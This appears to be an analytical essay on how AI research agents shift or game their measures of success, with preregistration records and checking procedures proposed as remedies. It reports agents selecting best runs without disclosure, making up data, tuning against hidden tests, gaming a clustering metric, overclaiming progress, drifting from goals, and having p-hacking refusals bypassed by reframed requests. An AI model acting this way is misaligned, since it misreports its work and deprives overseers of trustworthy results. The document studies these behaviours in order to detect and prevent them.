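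Both systems did, however, select experiments using their test results. Each runs many experiments and uses an internal scoring step to decide which ones to write up. Machine-learning researchers normally make such choices on validation data and keep a separate test set for a single final check. In these systems, the scoring step could see the test results, and it systematically favoured experiments that did well on the test set, even when their training or validation results were weak. Luo and colleagues compare this to p-hacking. The metric stays the same and the reported score is real, so comparing the plan with the paper would not reveal a problem. But the score has the same upward bias as the best of ten equal variants, described earlier. The cause is the software's design, which its developers could fix by hiding test scores from the scoring step.

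Two further experiments tested how systems choose data. In one, Luo and colleagues offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names, showed it the best previous score on each, and asked it to pick four. Previous scores were higher on the easier datasets. The systems tended to pick datasets with high previous scores, or the first few on the list. They did not cherry-pick the datasets on which their own methods did well.

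In the other, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels to find out whether the systems peeked at the test set. With 20% of the test labels wrong, even a system that had learned the true rule should score only about 80%, so a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the answers. Neither system peeked, but both occasionally made up synthetic data or used only part of the data provided, and left this out of the paper. Readers would then wrongly assume that the score came from using the full dataset provided.

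Such faults are hard to detect from the paper alone. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for them, it was right 51% of the time with only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Surveys of finished AI-written papers will therefore miss much of the selection.

The clearest reported case of agents themselves selecting which results to report comes from InnovationEval (Owen, 2026). According to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), a study of numbers that agents attach to the wrong experiment, agents carried out many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. They disclosed the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Once Owen removed the selection that the task did not permit, little of the claimed improvement remained.

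Picking the best result separately for each dataset inflates the reported score more than picking one best model. Suppose ten models are equally good and an agent scores them on four datasets, with independent noise of the same size on each score. If the agent picks the best of the ten on each dataset, every chosen score is too high by 1.54 standard deviations of a single score on average, and so is their mean. If it instead picks the one model with the highest average, the noise partly cancels across the four datasets, and the average overstates the truth by 1.54/√4, or 0.77 standard deviations. Adding more datasets would shrink the second error but not the first.

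AutoResearchEval contains similar cases. In one, an agent building detectors for network attacks sent 128 submissions to the scoring service and kept the cut-offs that gave the highest accuracy on the hidden test data. The judge accepted the result as valid, but Fei and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this tuning.

In two other runs, agents came closer to changing their measure of success. In one, an agent working on simulated slip signals concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy, although an earlier version of its simulation, with stronger signals, had produced 100%. Fei and colleagues think the agent engineered the negative result by weakening the signals, but it may instead have taken the perfect score as a sign that the data were too easy. Either way, the choice of data determined the conclusion, so a reader would need to know about both versions.

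In the other run, an agent was simulating how people and AI systems might share the work of processing archives. When its first simulation contradicted its hypothesis, the agent decided that its measure was flawed, because AI-only processing won simply by being 8.5 times as fast. It wrote a second simulation around a new quality threshold, but that version ran too slowly, and the run ended without a report. The objection may have been sound, but the agent acted on it after seeing a result, so reporting only the second result would have been outcome switching.

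### When the user asks for a particular result

The agents in these studies had general instructions to do good research, but users are sometimes less neutral. *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, February 2026) found that whether these two widely used coding agents refused depended on how the request was worded. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), which is about a company's agent that sometimes suggested p-hacking to its users, cites that paper as showing that a reframed request can get past a refusal. One such reframing is to ask whether there is any valid reason to remove an inconvenient date. The setting also matters. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports frontier agents that refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another.

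In an experiment with the same two coding agents, the success criterion itself shifted. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) compared a default prompt with one that told the agents to look among "alternative analytically defensible approaches" for the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimated effects barely changed, but Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. In one run, the agent loosened the threshold for support to include a result with p = 0.10.

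Under an either-or rule, the hypothesis counts as supported if at least one of two main coefficients is negative and significant. This gives two chances for a false success without relaxing either threshold. Codex used such a rule in 5 of 20 cases under the confirmatory prompt and in 1 of 20 by default, though with numbers this small, the increase could be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.18). The two agents also responded differently to the prompt. Across 193 analytic decisions, one agent's shifts were unrelated to the other's (r = −0.06), so a safeguard designed for one may not work for the other.

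This is the closest any of these experiments comes to isolating a changed success criterion, and a reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed the change. The experiment does not show how often agents move the threshold unprompted, because the researchers had asked for a favourable reading. Such a request may not look improper, though. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) points out that a user interested in robustness might ask an agent to try other defensible approaches and select the one closest to the original result. Trying other defensible approaches is good practice, but asking for the closest match tells the agent to choose its analysis by its outcome.

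### Agents that gave up their best claims

Some agents working on their own for days have moved in the opposite direction. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and access to computing hardware for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

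Kirgis and colleagues surveyed their collaborators before the runs, and 7 of 11 expected the agent to p-hack or cherry-pick. The team reviewed the agents' model calls and all their committed code, and found no sign of hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. One agent, studying the personas that language models adopt, planned to report that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviour, but dropped that claim after an early test found no effect. Later it gave a rival method the same training budget as its own, and the comparison overturned the paper's new main claim. On its last day it tried another method, which failed, and it recorded the failure.

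The helper agents to which the main agents delegated work were less reliable, and invented or misrepresented results five times. The main agents were instructed to double-check this work and caught all five before the final drafts.

David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, nevertheless wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices". His remark is compatible with the log review because Kirgis and colleagues counted reward hacking only if a paper deceived its reviewer into giving a high score to an attractive but unsupported result. An agent can report every number truthfully and still change what the paper is about in response to each result. Some of the collaborators argued that settling too early on a negative finding was similar to reward hacking.

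In the second paper, the agent's task was to design a detector that flags when new data differ from the data a tabular model was trained on. It considered six approaches and rejected them all within fourteen hours. It then changed its goal and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called the step from a few failed attempts to a general impossibility "a huge leap". The experiment required the agent to write a paper and gave it no way to abstain. But a negative claim formed after experiments fail needs a fresh test as much as a positive one would. An auditor who looked only for changes that favour significance, as the auditors of trials did, would not have flagged this change.

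Kirgis and colleagues reran this task with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own software for coding agents. That agent registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. So agents can keep to a plan and accept an unwelcome answer, which is evidence that they don't always bend the measure towards success. But the study had only five runs, including two pilots, on two research questions. Even if all five were independent and free of misreporting, the true rate of misreporting could be as high as 45% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). The team also told the agents that reviewers would grade their work, which may have made the agents more careful.

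### Instructions that fade during a long run

Even honest agents can stop following a plan. Kirgis and colleagues set rules on how long to explore before writing, when to use outside reviews, and how long the paper could be. The agents acknowledged the exploration rules at first but later ignored them. The personas agent had budgeted 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, and one agent never used the paid review it had been given.

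Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to the way agents handle long records. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the software periodically condenses the history of the run, and instructions can lose their force in the process. However, a software fault forced the session to restart 14 times in the detector run but only five times in the personas run, and each restart erased some of the agent's accumulated context. Both runs showed the same failings, so loss of context may matter, but losing more of it did not visibly make things worse.

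None of the forgotten rules concerned the primary outcome or the success criterion. But Kirgis and colleagues expect the problem to extend beyond their setup, and there is no obvious reason an agent would remember a threshold stated once in an opening prompt better than it remembers a page limit. Fei and colleagues found goal drift in only 62 of their 800 runs, 21 of them by Qwen3.7-Max, but their runs were limited to four hours, which leaves much less time to forget an instruction than six days does. An agent that forgot its success criterion might report the wrong measure without having looked for a better result, and its final paper would look the same as one from an agent that had looked for one.

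Repeating the instructions may help, but it does not fully solve the problem. In the rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent read a single file at every turn that contained nearly all the instructions, and it still submitted a draft with misformatted figures and no appendices.

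## Writing down what counts as success before the run

A supervisor can tell that an agent has changed its measure of success only if someone wrote down the original in enough detail. Clinical researchers have worked out how much detail that takes, and most of their answer applies to agents too.

### The parts of an outcome

ClinicalTrials.gov's *protocol definitions* list three text fields for a primary outcome. The title names the measure, the description explains the metric, and the time frame specifies when investigators assess each participant, not how long the whole study lasts.

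*SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), an international guideline for trial protocols, is more exact. The outcomes item on its 34-item checklist calls for the measurement, the form in which each participant's value enters the analysis, the method of summarising each group, and the time point. *Guidance for defining outcomes in clinical trials* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the underlying concept and any cut-off, and separates each patient's value from the summary of the group. Ying, Li and colleagues revised their scheme against 3,424 outcomes from 225 trials until new batches contained no cases it couldn't handle.

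| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | What the investigators want to know about | Severity of depression |
| Measurement | The instrument, or the event they observe | Total score on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire |
| Form | Final value, change, or time to an event | Change since week 0 |
| Cut-off | The line a value must cross, if there is one | None |
| Summary | How they combine the values in each group | Mean |
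| Time point | When they take the value that counts | Week 8 |

Many registry entries give only an instrument and measurement times, such as "PHQ-9 at weeks 0, 4, 8 and 12". Ying and colleagues calculate that up to 27 results could fit that entry. For example, three follow-up weeks, three forms (the score, the change in points and the percentage change) and three summaries (the mean, the median and the share of patients past a cut-off) give 27 combinations.

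Suppose average scores fall from 18 to 10 on a drug and from 16 to 9 on placebo. The drug looks better than placebo if the investigators report the change (8 points against 7), but worse if they report the final score (10 against 9), because lower scores are better. The entry doesn't say which of the listed weeks counts, so they can also choose the one when the groups differ most. If the averages don't favor the drug, they can count the patients who improved, and then decide whether "improved" means a score below 10, a score below 5 or a fall by half. All of these are PHQ-9 results from a listed week, so an auditor comparing the paper with the registry would find that they matched.

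Entries this vague are normal. Ying, Ninan and colleagues (2026), in *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration*, examined 538 outcomes that investigators had registered before their trials began, and judged only 12.8% of them complete. In the latest versions of the same trials' entries, 74.5% of outcomes were complete. Investigators therefore supplied much of the detail after the trial had started, when some probably already had results. Protocols tend to be more complete than registry entries. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the guideline's companion document, cites two reviews in which 83% and 90% of protocols gave the form of the outcome, and 82% and 94% gave the time point. But those reviews scored each part separately, which is an easier standard than requiring nearly all of them at once.

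A language model can catch many of these gaps before work begins. Ying, Ninan and colleagues tested one that flagged 91% of the incomplete outcomes in the early entries and wrongly flagged about 12% of the complete ones. In the later entries, where most definitions were already complete, it caught only 67% of the incomplete ones. A supervisor could run a similar check on an agent's record for a dollar or two at most, but should still read the record.

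### What an agent's record has to add

Trial guidelines have no field for a training checkpoint or a scoring script. Vaccaro's preregistration paper comes closer, listing 31 choices that a researcher can adjust until the desired result appears. They include the model version, the wording of prompts, the computing budget for each condition, the rule for retrying failed answers and the method of averaging across runs. Vaccaro wrote the list for experiments in which AI agents are the subjects, answering questions much as human volunteers would, so it needs some adjustment for a research agent, which is the experimenter. The choices about prompts, retries and scoring apply to any study that puts questions to a model. The list mostly omits choices about training, because the subjects usually arrive already trained, and the split between training and test data, which such experiments often don't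 have.

Vaccaro's template also requires a decision rule, such as a significance threshold or a minimum effect. If a language model will grade the answers, the researcher must also set the model's version and prompt in advance. Beyond this, an agent's record should state which results would count as failure. That would have shown that the agent could hardly fail to meet the criterion in the earlier run on three converging technologies.

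Time points matter in agent research too. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks in which Amazon used agents to improve two systems behind its book recommendations. One system was measured by how often a customer's next purchase was among the six books most similar to an earlier one. The abstract reports a 1.82-fold improvement over a system that engineers had tuned by hand. That figure is from the best of 11 evaluation dates, and the average across all 11 is 1.63. The paper reports both, but a record naming one date, or the average, would have settled in advance which was the main result.

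### An invented record

Later sections also use the following invented example. A language model sometimes refuses harmless requests. For instance, it might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process because the question contains the word "kill". A research agent has to find out whether a change to the model's training reduces these wrongful refusals.

| Field | Entry in the record | What the agent could do if the field were blank |
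|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 1, 1 June 2026, before training begins | Write the record after seeing scores |
| Hypothesis | The training change makes the model refuse fewer harmless prompts | Turn the study into one about politeness |
| Comparison | The same base model, trained with and without the change, all other settings equal | Choose a weaker model to compare against |
| Dataset and split | 1,000 harmless test prompts, 200 each on medicine, law, chemistry, computer security and fiction; neither model trains on them | Report only the topics that improved |
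| Primary outcome | Refusal rate: refused prompts divided by 1,000 | Report a helpfulness rating instead |
| Metric code | Scoring script 1.0, with a fixed grader model and grading prompt; a warning with no help counts as a refusal | Adopt a looser definition of an answer |
| Checkpoint | The final one, after 2,000 training steps | Report whichever checkpoint scored best |
| Repeats | One training run per model, with the random seed chosen beforehand; one answer per prompt | Retrain until a run looks good |
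| Exclusions | None; if the model returns nothing, the script asks once more and then counts a refusal | Drop awkward prompts |
| Success criterion | A measured fall of at least 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval that excludes zero | Accept a smaller fall |
| Failure | Any other result | Call a near miss "promising" |
| Secondary outcomes | Refusal rate in each topic; refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts | Promote one of them to the main result |

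If the criterion were a fall of "3%", a drop from 12% to 11.6% would satisfy it, because 11.6 is about 3% less than 12. Specifying "percentage points" rules out that reading.

The record should also fix how the agent calculates the interval. Both models answer the same prompts, so only the prompts on which they differ affect the result. Let b be the number that only the old model refuses, c the number that only the new model refuses, and n the total of 1,000. Then a standard approximation is:

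Fall = (b − c) / n

95% interval = fall ± 1.96 × √[ b + c − (b − c)²/n ] / n

If b is 50 and c is 20, the fall is 3.0 points with an interval from 1.4 to 4.6, and the study succeeds. If b is 35 and c is 15, the fall is 2.0 points with an interval from 0.6 to 3.4. This second result is statistically significant but still counts as a failure under the record. Without a written threshold, an agent could call it a success while reporting every number correctly.

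The threshold is fairly strict, because even if the training change lowers refusals by exactly 3 points, the measured fall will be below 3 about half the time by chance. Trialists who follow SPIRIT state the assumptions behind their sample size, and an agent that worked through its own before the run would notice this problem. The interval also covers only the variation between prompts. With a single training run per model, a success would show only that one trained model refuses less than the other. To claim that the training method works in general, the agent would need several runs of each.

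### Storing the record

The agent needs to be able to read the record, because it may otherwise lose track of the criterion during a long run, but it shouldn't be able to edit the record and change the criterion without leaving a trace. A supervisor can store the file under an account that the agent has no permission to write to, and have a system outside the agent's control date it. Saving the file in the agent's own code repository isn't enough, because anyone with full control of a repository can rewrite its history, including the dates. The supervisor can also keep a copy of the file's hash, a short string computed from the contents. If anyone changes even one character, the file's hash will no longer match the copy.

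The scoring script and the test prompts need the same protection. In the invented study, the agent would submit its two trained models, and a separate program would run the script, return the scores and log the request. Chandran and colleagues similarly let agents read the evaluator's output but not change its code. The log is just as important, because an agent with unlimited submissions can tune its work to the hidden test, as the one with 128 submissions did. One submission per model is enough here, and the agent can use a different set of prompts while developing the training change.

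These precautions protect the definition of success, but they don't make an agent follow instructions. In the second Amazon system, the agent tested training for 100 epochs (passes through the data) at least six times over several runs, even though its instruction file included a warning that this caused overfitting and an instruction not to test it again. Wherever possible, then, the supervisor should build the rule into the software, for example with an evaluation program that rejects every checkpoint except the one at step 2,000, so that the rule holds even if the agent forgets it.

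### When the recorded measure is wrong

A fixed measure can be a bad one, and the agent may pursue it anyway. The second Amazon system sorted books into clusters, then into smaller clusters within those, over several levels. Its main metric was weighted coherence, based on the average similarity of the books within clusters at the first three levels:

Weighted coherence = 0.5 × L1 + 0.3 × L2 + 0.2 × L3

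The agent found that it could raise this score just by allowing more clusters. Smaller clusters contain more similar books, but at the deeper levels many of them shrank to a single book, which made the hierarchy useless for browsing. Chandran and colleagues had to restrict the number of levels and add a measure of cluster usability. The agent gamed the metric without touching the evaluator, although they state elsewhere that an evaluator the agent cannot edit prevents this.

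Even after those additions, none of the 15 runs, which included more than 150 experiments in total, met all three of the team's criteria: coherence, genre purity and median cluster size. Chandran and colleagues conclude that the criteria conflict by nature. They may be right, but the agent was still optimising a single target, so it wasn't searching directly for a solution that met all three. They also report that the agent never questioned the metric or asked whether the targets were feasible. The setup let it change the model and its training but not the evaluation, so the study can't show whether an agent would criticise its metric if asked.

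This is a drawback of fixing the outcome, but letting the agent replace the metric mid-run would be a poor remedy. The people supervising the Amazon runs found the problem by checking results between runs, and they could see what had gone wrong because the definition of coherence had stayed the same. A record can also include secondary outcomes that show when a good result on the main measure is misleading. In the invented study, a model that answered every request, however dangerous, would have a perfect 0% refusal rate on harmless prompts, so the study also includes 500 harmful prompts to catch this. If the measure still turns out to be wrong, the supervisor can approve an amendment, which a later section covers.

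### Exploration and the dispute over preregistration

Much good research starts without a hypothesis precise enough to record. During an unrelated experiment, the agent working on the first Amazon system noticed that the hand-tuned system covered only about 17% of the catalogue, because it left out books with no purchase history. The agent found a way to place the missing books using their text alone, which increased coverage 5.8-fold. Nobody had asked for this work, and it did not improve the recorded metric.

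An outcome record would not have ruled out that discovery, because the agent could still have reported it as exploratory. Vaccaro gives the same answer to the worry that planning prevents unexpected findings. For designs that depend on early results, the template allows rules written in advance, such as switching to harder questions if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. An agent can similarly explore on development data, then write the record, and only then open the test set. Vaccaro concedes that planning takes effort and that researchers who keep strictly to a plan will sometimes report an analysis they no longer think is the best one.

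Vaccaro reports that Horton and colleagues questioned in 2023 whether preregistration is worth having for experiments that take a dollar and half a minute to run. Vaccaro replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable result without anyone knowing. The reply is convincing but incomplete, because low cost also makes it easier to repeat a result on fresh data. In the invented study, a second set of 1,000 prompts would be a strong check on a surprising success, but rerunning the published code on the original prompts would not, because the code would still contain any lucky choices.

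A researcher can also explore first and then register only the version that worked. To make this harder, Vaccaro asks researchers to report how many prompts and models they tried during piloting, but admits that dishonest researchers can lie about it. Supervisors of agents are better able to catch this, because they can compare the date of the record with the logs of every earlier experiment.

Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, raises the more basic objection that reusing data does not in itself invalidate a result. She argues that the statistics need to account for the whole procedure that produced the result, and that researchers can do this without preregistration, for example by correcting for the number of tests. She also warns that requiring preregistration penalises exploratory work, on which machine learning has long relied,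 and favours questions that are easy to formalise in advance.

Her statistical point is correct, but correcting for the number of tests works only if the analyst knows how many there were. Agents' logs may make that number easier to establish than it is for human researchers, but it is still hard to know which other tests an agent would have run if the data had come out differently. With a record written beforehand, the analyst doesn't need to know this. Vaccaro cites evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with less selective reporting, although researchers who preregister may also be more careful in other ways.

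Hullman mainly objects to AI reviewers that would rank or reject papers by whether the study was preregistered. She accepts that preregistration helps readers distinguish a prediction from an explanation devised afterwards, and a supervisor who uses the record written before the run to check what an agent changed relies only on that benefit. Her warning applies if the supervisor starts rewarding agents for tidy records, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to choose a hypothesis that is simple to specify and almost certain to pass.

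## How an agent can notice that it has changed the measure

An outcome record is only useful if someone compares the report with it. The agent could do this earliest, because it is present when the change happens, but it may not realise it has changed anything. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RegCheck* that some human authors also fail to notice their departures from a registered plan, and so don't report them, because checking takes so much work.

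### A failed study with one good number

In the invented study of wrongful refusals, suppose the agent has trained the new model and scored it against the old one. The old model alone refuses 43 prompts and the new model alone refuses 32, so the refusal rate has fallen by 1.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 2.8. The record requires a fall of at least 3 points and an interval that excludes zero, so the study has failed on both counts.

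The agent next looks at the refusal rate in each topic, which the record lists as a secondary outcome. On medical prompts the rate has fallen by 4.2 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 8.1. If this were the primary outcome, it would meet both parts of the criterion. The agent writes a draft that opens with the claim that the training change reduces wrongful refusals in medicine, and it moves the overall rate to an appendix.

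### Why the switch is hard to see from inside

Each step towards that draft looks reasonable, but together they replace the primary outcome. The agent was supposed to calculate the topic rates, a large difference between topics is worth a closer look, and refusing a medical question probably does more harm than refusing one about fiction. In *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe research agents that abandon their question through "locally reasonable steps". In their example, an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and ends up working on benchmarks for prompting techniques. They argue that by then the new goal has become normal in the agent's working text, so reminders of the old one may not be enough. This is a position paper with no experiments, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how often this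 happens.

Agents can also lose track of their instructions during a long run. *Technical Report* (2025) measured how far agents strayed from an assigned goal as their working text grew past 100,000 tokens, or word fragments. All the agents drifted more when they had to adapt over a long period while under pressure to pursue something else. Newer models are steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents told to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund mostly kept to that goal under pressure. But when researchers gave them the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued its drift. A research agent that resumes work from its own notes could do the same if those notes already treat medicine as the main outcome.

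An agent can also easily justify a choice once it knows the result. It can defend choosing medicine by arguing that sick people need answers. If legal prompts had improved most, it could have mentioned people who can't afford a lawyer, or for computer security, people trying to protect their systems. Because the agent could have made a good argument for whichever topic came out best, a good argument for medicine is no evidence that it would have chosen medicine without seeing the scores.

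### Five checks before the report is final

The agent can ask itself more specific questions than whether it has been honest. It can use the first question below to establish whether the measure changed, and the others to help judge how misleading the change could be.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the draft claim with the outcome record, part by part | Differences in the data, metric, threshold or time point | Choices that a vague record left open |
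| 2. Ask whether the agent had seen results when the change arose | Changes that the results could have influenced | Indirect hints, such as scores on development data |
| 3. Ask whether the agent would have proposed the change if the original outcome had succeeded | Changes prompted by disappointment | Cases where the agent guesses wrongly about itself |
| 4. Ask whether the change moves the verdict towards success | Changes that rescue a failed study | Changes that make a failure sound more important |
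| 5. Count the alternatives tried | Results that look good because there were many chances | Options the agent considered but did not record |

RegCheck, a tool by Cummins and colleagues, shows how to do the first check. For each part of the study, such as the sample size or the primary outcome, it finds the relevant passages in the registration and the paper. A language model then reports a deviation, no deviation or too little evidence to tell, and the user can click through to the quoted passages. The tool makes a separate request for each part because an early mistake can affect later answers when a model answers several questions at once.

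Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. The registered outcome is the change in HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar, at week 24. The trial's paper instead reports the share of patients whose HbA1c is below 7.0% at week 24. A reader could easily miss the difference because the measurement and the week are the same. The tool can miss real switches and flag false ones. Its developers have not yet measured its accuracy, though they report good results from informal testing.

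In the refusal study, the first check shows that the record's primary outcome covers all 1,000 prompts, whereas the draft's main claim covers only medicine. It also reveals a less obvious change to the medical group. The record has 200 medical prompts, but 4.2% of 200 is 8.4, which isn't a whole number of prompts. The agent had counted 15 chemistry prompts about medicines as medical, which made the group 215. On the original 200 prompts, the fall is 4.0 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 7.9. Regrouping made little difference here, but it was a second unreported change, and the agent could have overlooked it while concentrating on the first.

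The second check is a question of fact, so it is easier to answer than a question about motive. The agent had seen every score before it moved medicine to the top of the draft. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a study of an autonomous research system, shows how precise the answer can be. Its researchers amended their plan to count a pilot as the first run, and they report doing so after seeing the results of three later runs but before starting the next one. They also had AI models review the resulting papers, and decided to use reviews of the PDFs as the main result after seeing one model's reviews of the source text. They disclosed when they made that decision and put the earlier reviews in an appendix.

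If the agent says it had not seen results, it should say what it had seen. Even if it hasn't opened the test set, it may have learned from development scores which topic was likely to do best.

In the third check, the agent imagines a different result. If the overall refusal rate had fallen by 3.5 points with a clear interval, the agent would presumably have reported that and left medicine among the secondary outcomes, so the failure prompted the change. The change could still be justified, because researchers tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, and the bugs they find may be real. But they may not look as hard after a success, when a bug could have produced the good result.

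Wang and colleagues distinguish between reformulations driven by evidence and those driven by drift. A reformulation is driven by evidence if the agent has learned that the original question was badly posed, and by drift if the new question merely suits what the agent is now doing. In the refusal study, the agent has learned only that the overall refusal rate didn't fall enough, which isn't evidence that the rate is a bad measure.

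The draft fails the fourth check because it turns a failure into a success, which is the strongest reason for suspicion so far. Passing this check would not have been very reassuring, because a change can make a paper more impressive without making its result positive. For example, the agent described earlier failed to build a detector and then claimed that none could exist, a negative conclusion that would make a more impressive paper than a failed attempt.

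The fifth check shows how easily chance could have produced the medical result. If the training change does nothing, the 95% interval for a single topic will still lie entirely above zero about 2.5% of the time. With five independent topics, the chance that at least one looks this favourable is:

1 − 0.975^5 = 11.9%

About one in eight studies of a useless training change would therefore show an apparently significant improvement on at least one of the five topics. To allow for five topics, a reader could use a 99% interval instead of a 95% one. For the medical prompts, the 99% interval runs from −1.0 to 9.4, which includes zero. The result is a good reason to test a fresh set of medical prompts, but it doesn't show that the training change works.

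The count of five may also be too low. If the agent had tried two grading prompts and two checkpoints, it would have had 20 results to choose from, and the chance would be up to almost 40%, depending on how much the results overlapped. The agent can't allow for choices it has forgotten. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that logs every hypothesis in a fixed template, with its motivation, the exact change, the computing budget and the result. Such a log makes experiments easy to count, but it will miss some alternatives unless the agent also logs its analyses, because a single experiment analyzed by five topics gives the agent five results to choose from.

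### Who should run the checks

The agent that did the run knows the most about it, but its assessment is the least independent. Park and Choi's pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (July 2026), tested how reliable an agent's claims of progress are. The agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app to increase sign-ups. A simulator outside the agent's reach calculated how many people in a fixed group would sign up, based on the page's size, the length of its text, the number of steps and whether it had a clear button to click. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds of editing, but simulated sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen in 56% of them.

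Park and Choi also tested three ways of deciding whether to keep each change. In the first, the agent's claim was enough. In the second, a stronger model read all the files, the latest edits and its own past decisions, with instructions to reject a change unless there was evidence for it. In the third, the decision was based on the simulator's count. They ran each version three times, with six rounds per run, starting from about 33 sign-ups.

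| What decided | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes rejected | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 100% | 0% | 77 |
| A stronger model | 40% | 38% | 87 |
| The simulator's count | 0%, by design | 0% | 113 |

When the agent's claim decided whether a change was kept, sign-ups rose to an average peak of 95 and then fell to 77 as the agent added plausible but harmful touches such as testimonials. The agent made each claim before the simulator had scored the change, so the claims were forecasts, not misreports of a number it had seen. The first version also never asked the agent to check its work, because the software kept any change the agent had made and explained. The study shows that an agent's routine claim of success can be worthless as evidence. It doesn't show how the agent would answer a specific question, such as whether its main result covers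 all 1,000 prompts.

In a second task, which is more relevant to comparing a draft with a record, success meant meeting five written requirements for the page, such as having a form and an email field. The stronger model could check these directly and made no mistakes. A separate model can read an outcome record and a draft just as directly, so it should be fairly good at the first check. It would be much less reliable at judging whether the medical improvement is real, because that depends on data nobody has collected. These results come from one agent model and two tasks, and the size of the effects depends on how Park and Choi built the simulator.

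Park and Choi changed one of their measures too. Their registered draft counted an error when a decider accepted a change that left sign-ups unchanged. The paper also counts accepted changes that reduced sign-ups. None of the three versions made any errors under the registered definition, so the main hypothesis is undecidable, but it is supported under the new one. The reason for the change is sound, because keeping a harmful edit is worse than keeping a useless one, but the change still fails the fourth check. Park and Choi disclosed it and gave the results under both definitions, so readers can see how much the result depends on it.

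A fresh copy of the same model can do the comparison without having spent hours on the study, but it may still favour the draft if it knows where the draft came from. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs that the researchers attributed to another model. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten models it tested rated work labelled as their own higher than work labelled as someone else's. Six both raised their scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as someone else's. A supervisor can reduce this bias by leaving the author's name off the draft.

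The supervisor should also leave out the history of the run at first, since a fresh copy that reads it might adopt the same drift. The copy needs only the record and the draft for the first and fourth checks. For the second and fifth, it also needs dated logs, but not the agent's account of why the change was a good idea. It can't answer the third check any better than the original agent can. The best test for that check is to replay the agent with a different result, which a later section covers.

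Fixed code is the hardest checker for an agent to influence. In the refusal study, a short program can confirm that the scoring script is unchanged, count the prompts, calculate the overall fall and print "failed". It would also have caught the 15 regrouped chemistry prompts. But code can't detect that a sentence in the abstract exaggerates or that the recorded measure is a poor one. In Park and Choi's study, the agent once removed a step that verified email addresses. The simulator counted the extra sign-ups as an improvement, while the stronger model reasonably rejected the change because it would let in unverified users.

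Code should therefore produce the verdict on the recorded outcome, a fresh copy of the agent should compare the draft's wording with the record, and the original agent should explain any differences the other two find.

### Questioning agents in the middle of a run

These checks come late if the agent runs them only once it has a draft. Researchers at Arcadia Impact have tried questioning agents while they work. Their August 2026 post, *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describes three of their runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents, which the post calls workers, competed on one research task for up to about 16 hours. Together they typically submitted a couple of hundred findings. Software scored each finding with a held-out metric, a test on material the workers couldn't see, and posted the score to a shared leaderboard.

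At intervals, the researchers copied a worker's conversation and asked the copy what its current goal was and whether it would behave differently if there were no competition. A judge model then scored how well the worker's stated goal and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted, from 0 (pursuing only the measurement) to 100 (pursuing the intended result).

The first task was to teach a model sets of linked concepts without making it less coherent. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone smoothly. The questioning revealed three problems. One worker had stopped its own experiment to copy a competitor. Another had dismissed the public metric, which workers could use for development, as "uninformative" and was optimising the held-out one directly. A third had decided that the held-out score was mostly noise, so it submitted more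 than ten near-identical versions in a row, hoping one would score well by chance. It said it would have stopped resubmitting much sooner without the competition.

The last two workers each left the official measure unchanged but made a high score on it less meaningful. The post describes this as minor cheating that did not spoil the run overall.

In the second run, changing the measure helped. The task was to train a behaviour into a model so that later training would not remove it. The workers reached the top of the scoring scale almost immediately, so they could no longer use the official metric to tell a good method from a better one. Without being told to, they designed harder tests and used them to improve their methods. Their result was correct and useful, and the researchers call this by far the most successful of the three runs. A repeat with one fewer worker had much the same outcome.

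The workers in that run had seen results before they changed the measure, but they changed it because they had achieved the original outcome too easily. The new tests made success harder, so the third and fourth checks would both have counted in their favour. An agent with a rule against ever changing its measure would have spent the run on a useless metric. The workers would still have needed to report the change.

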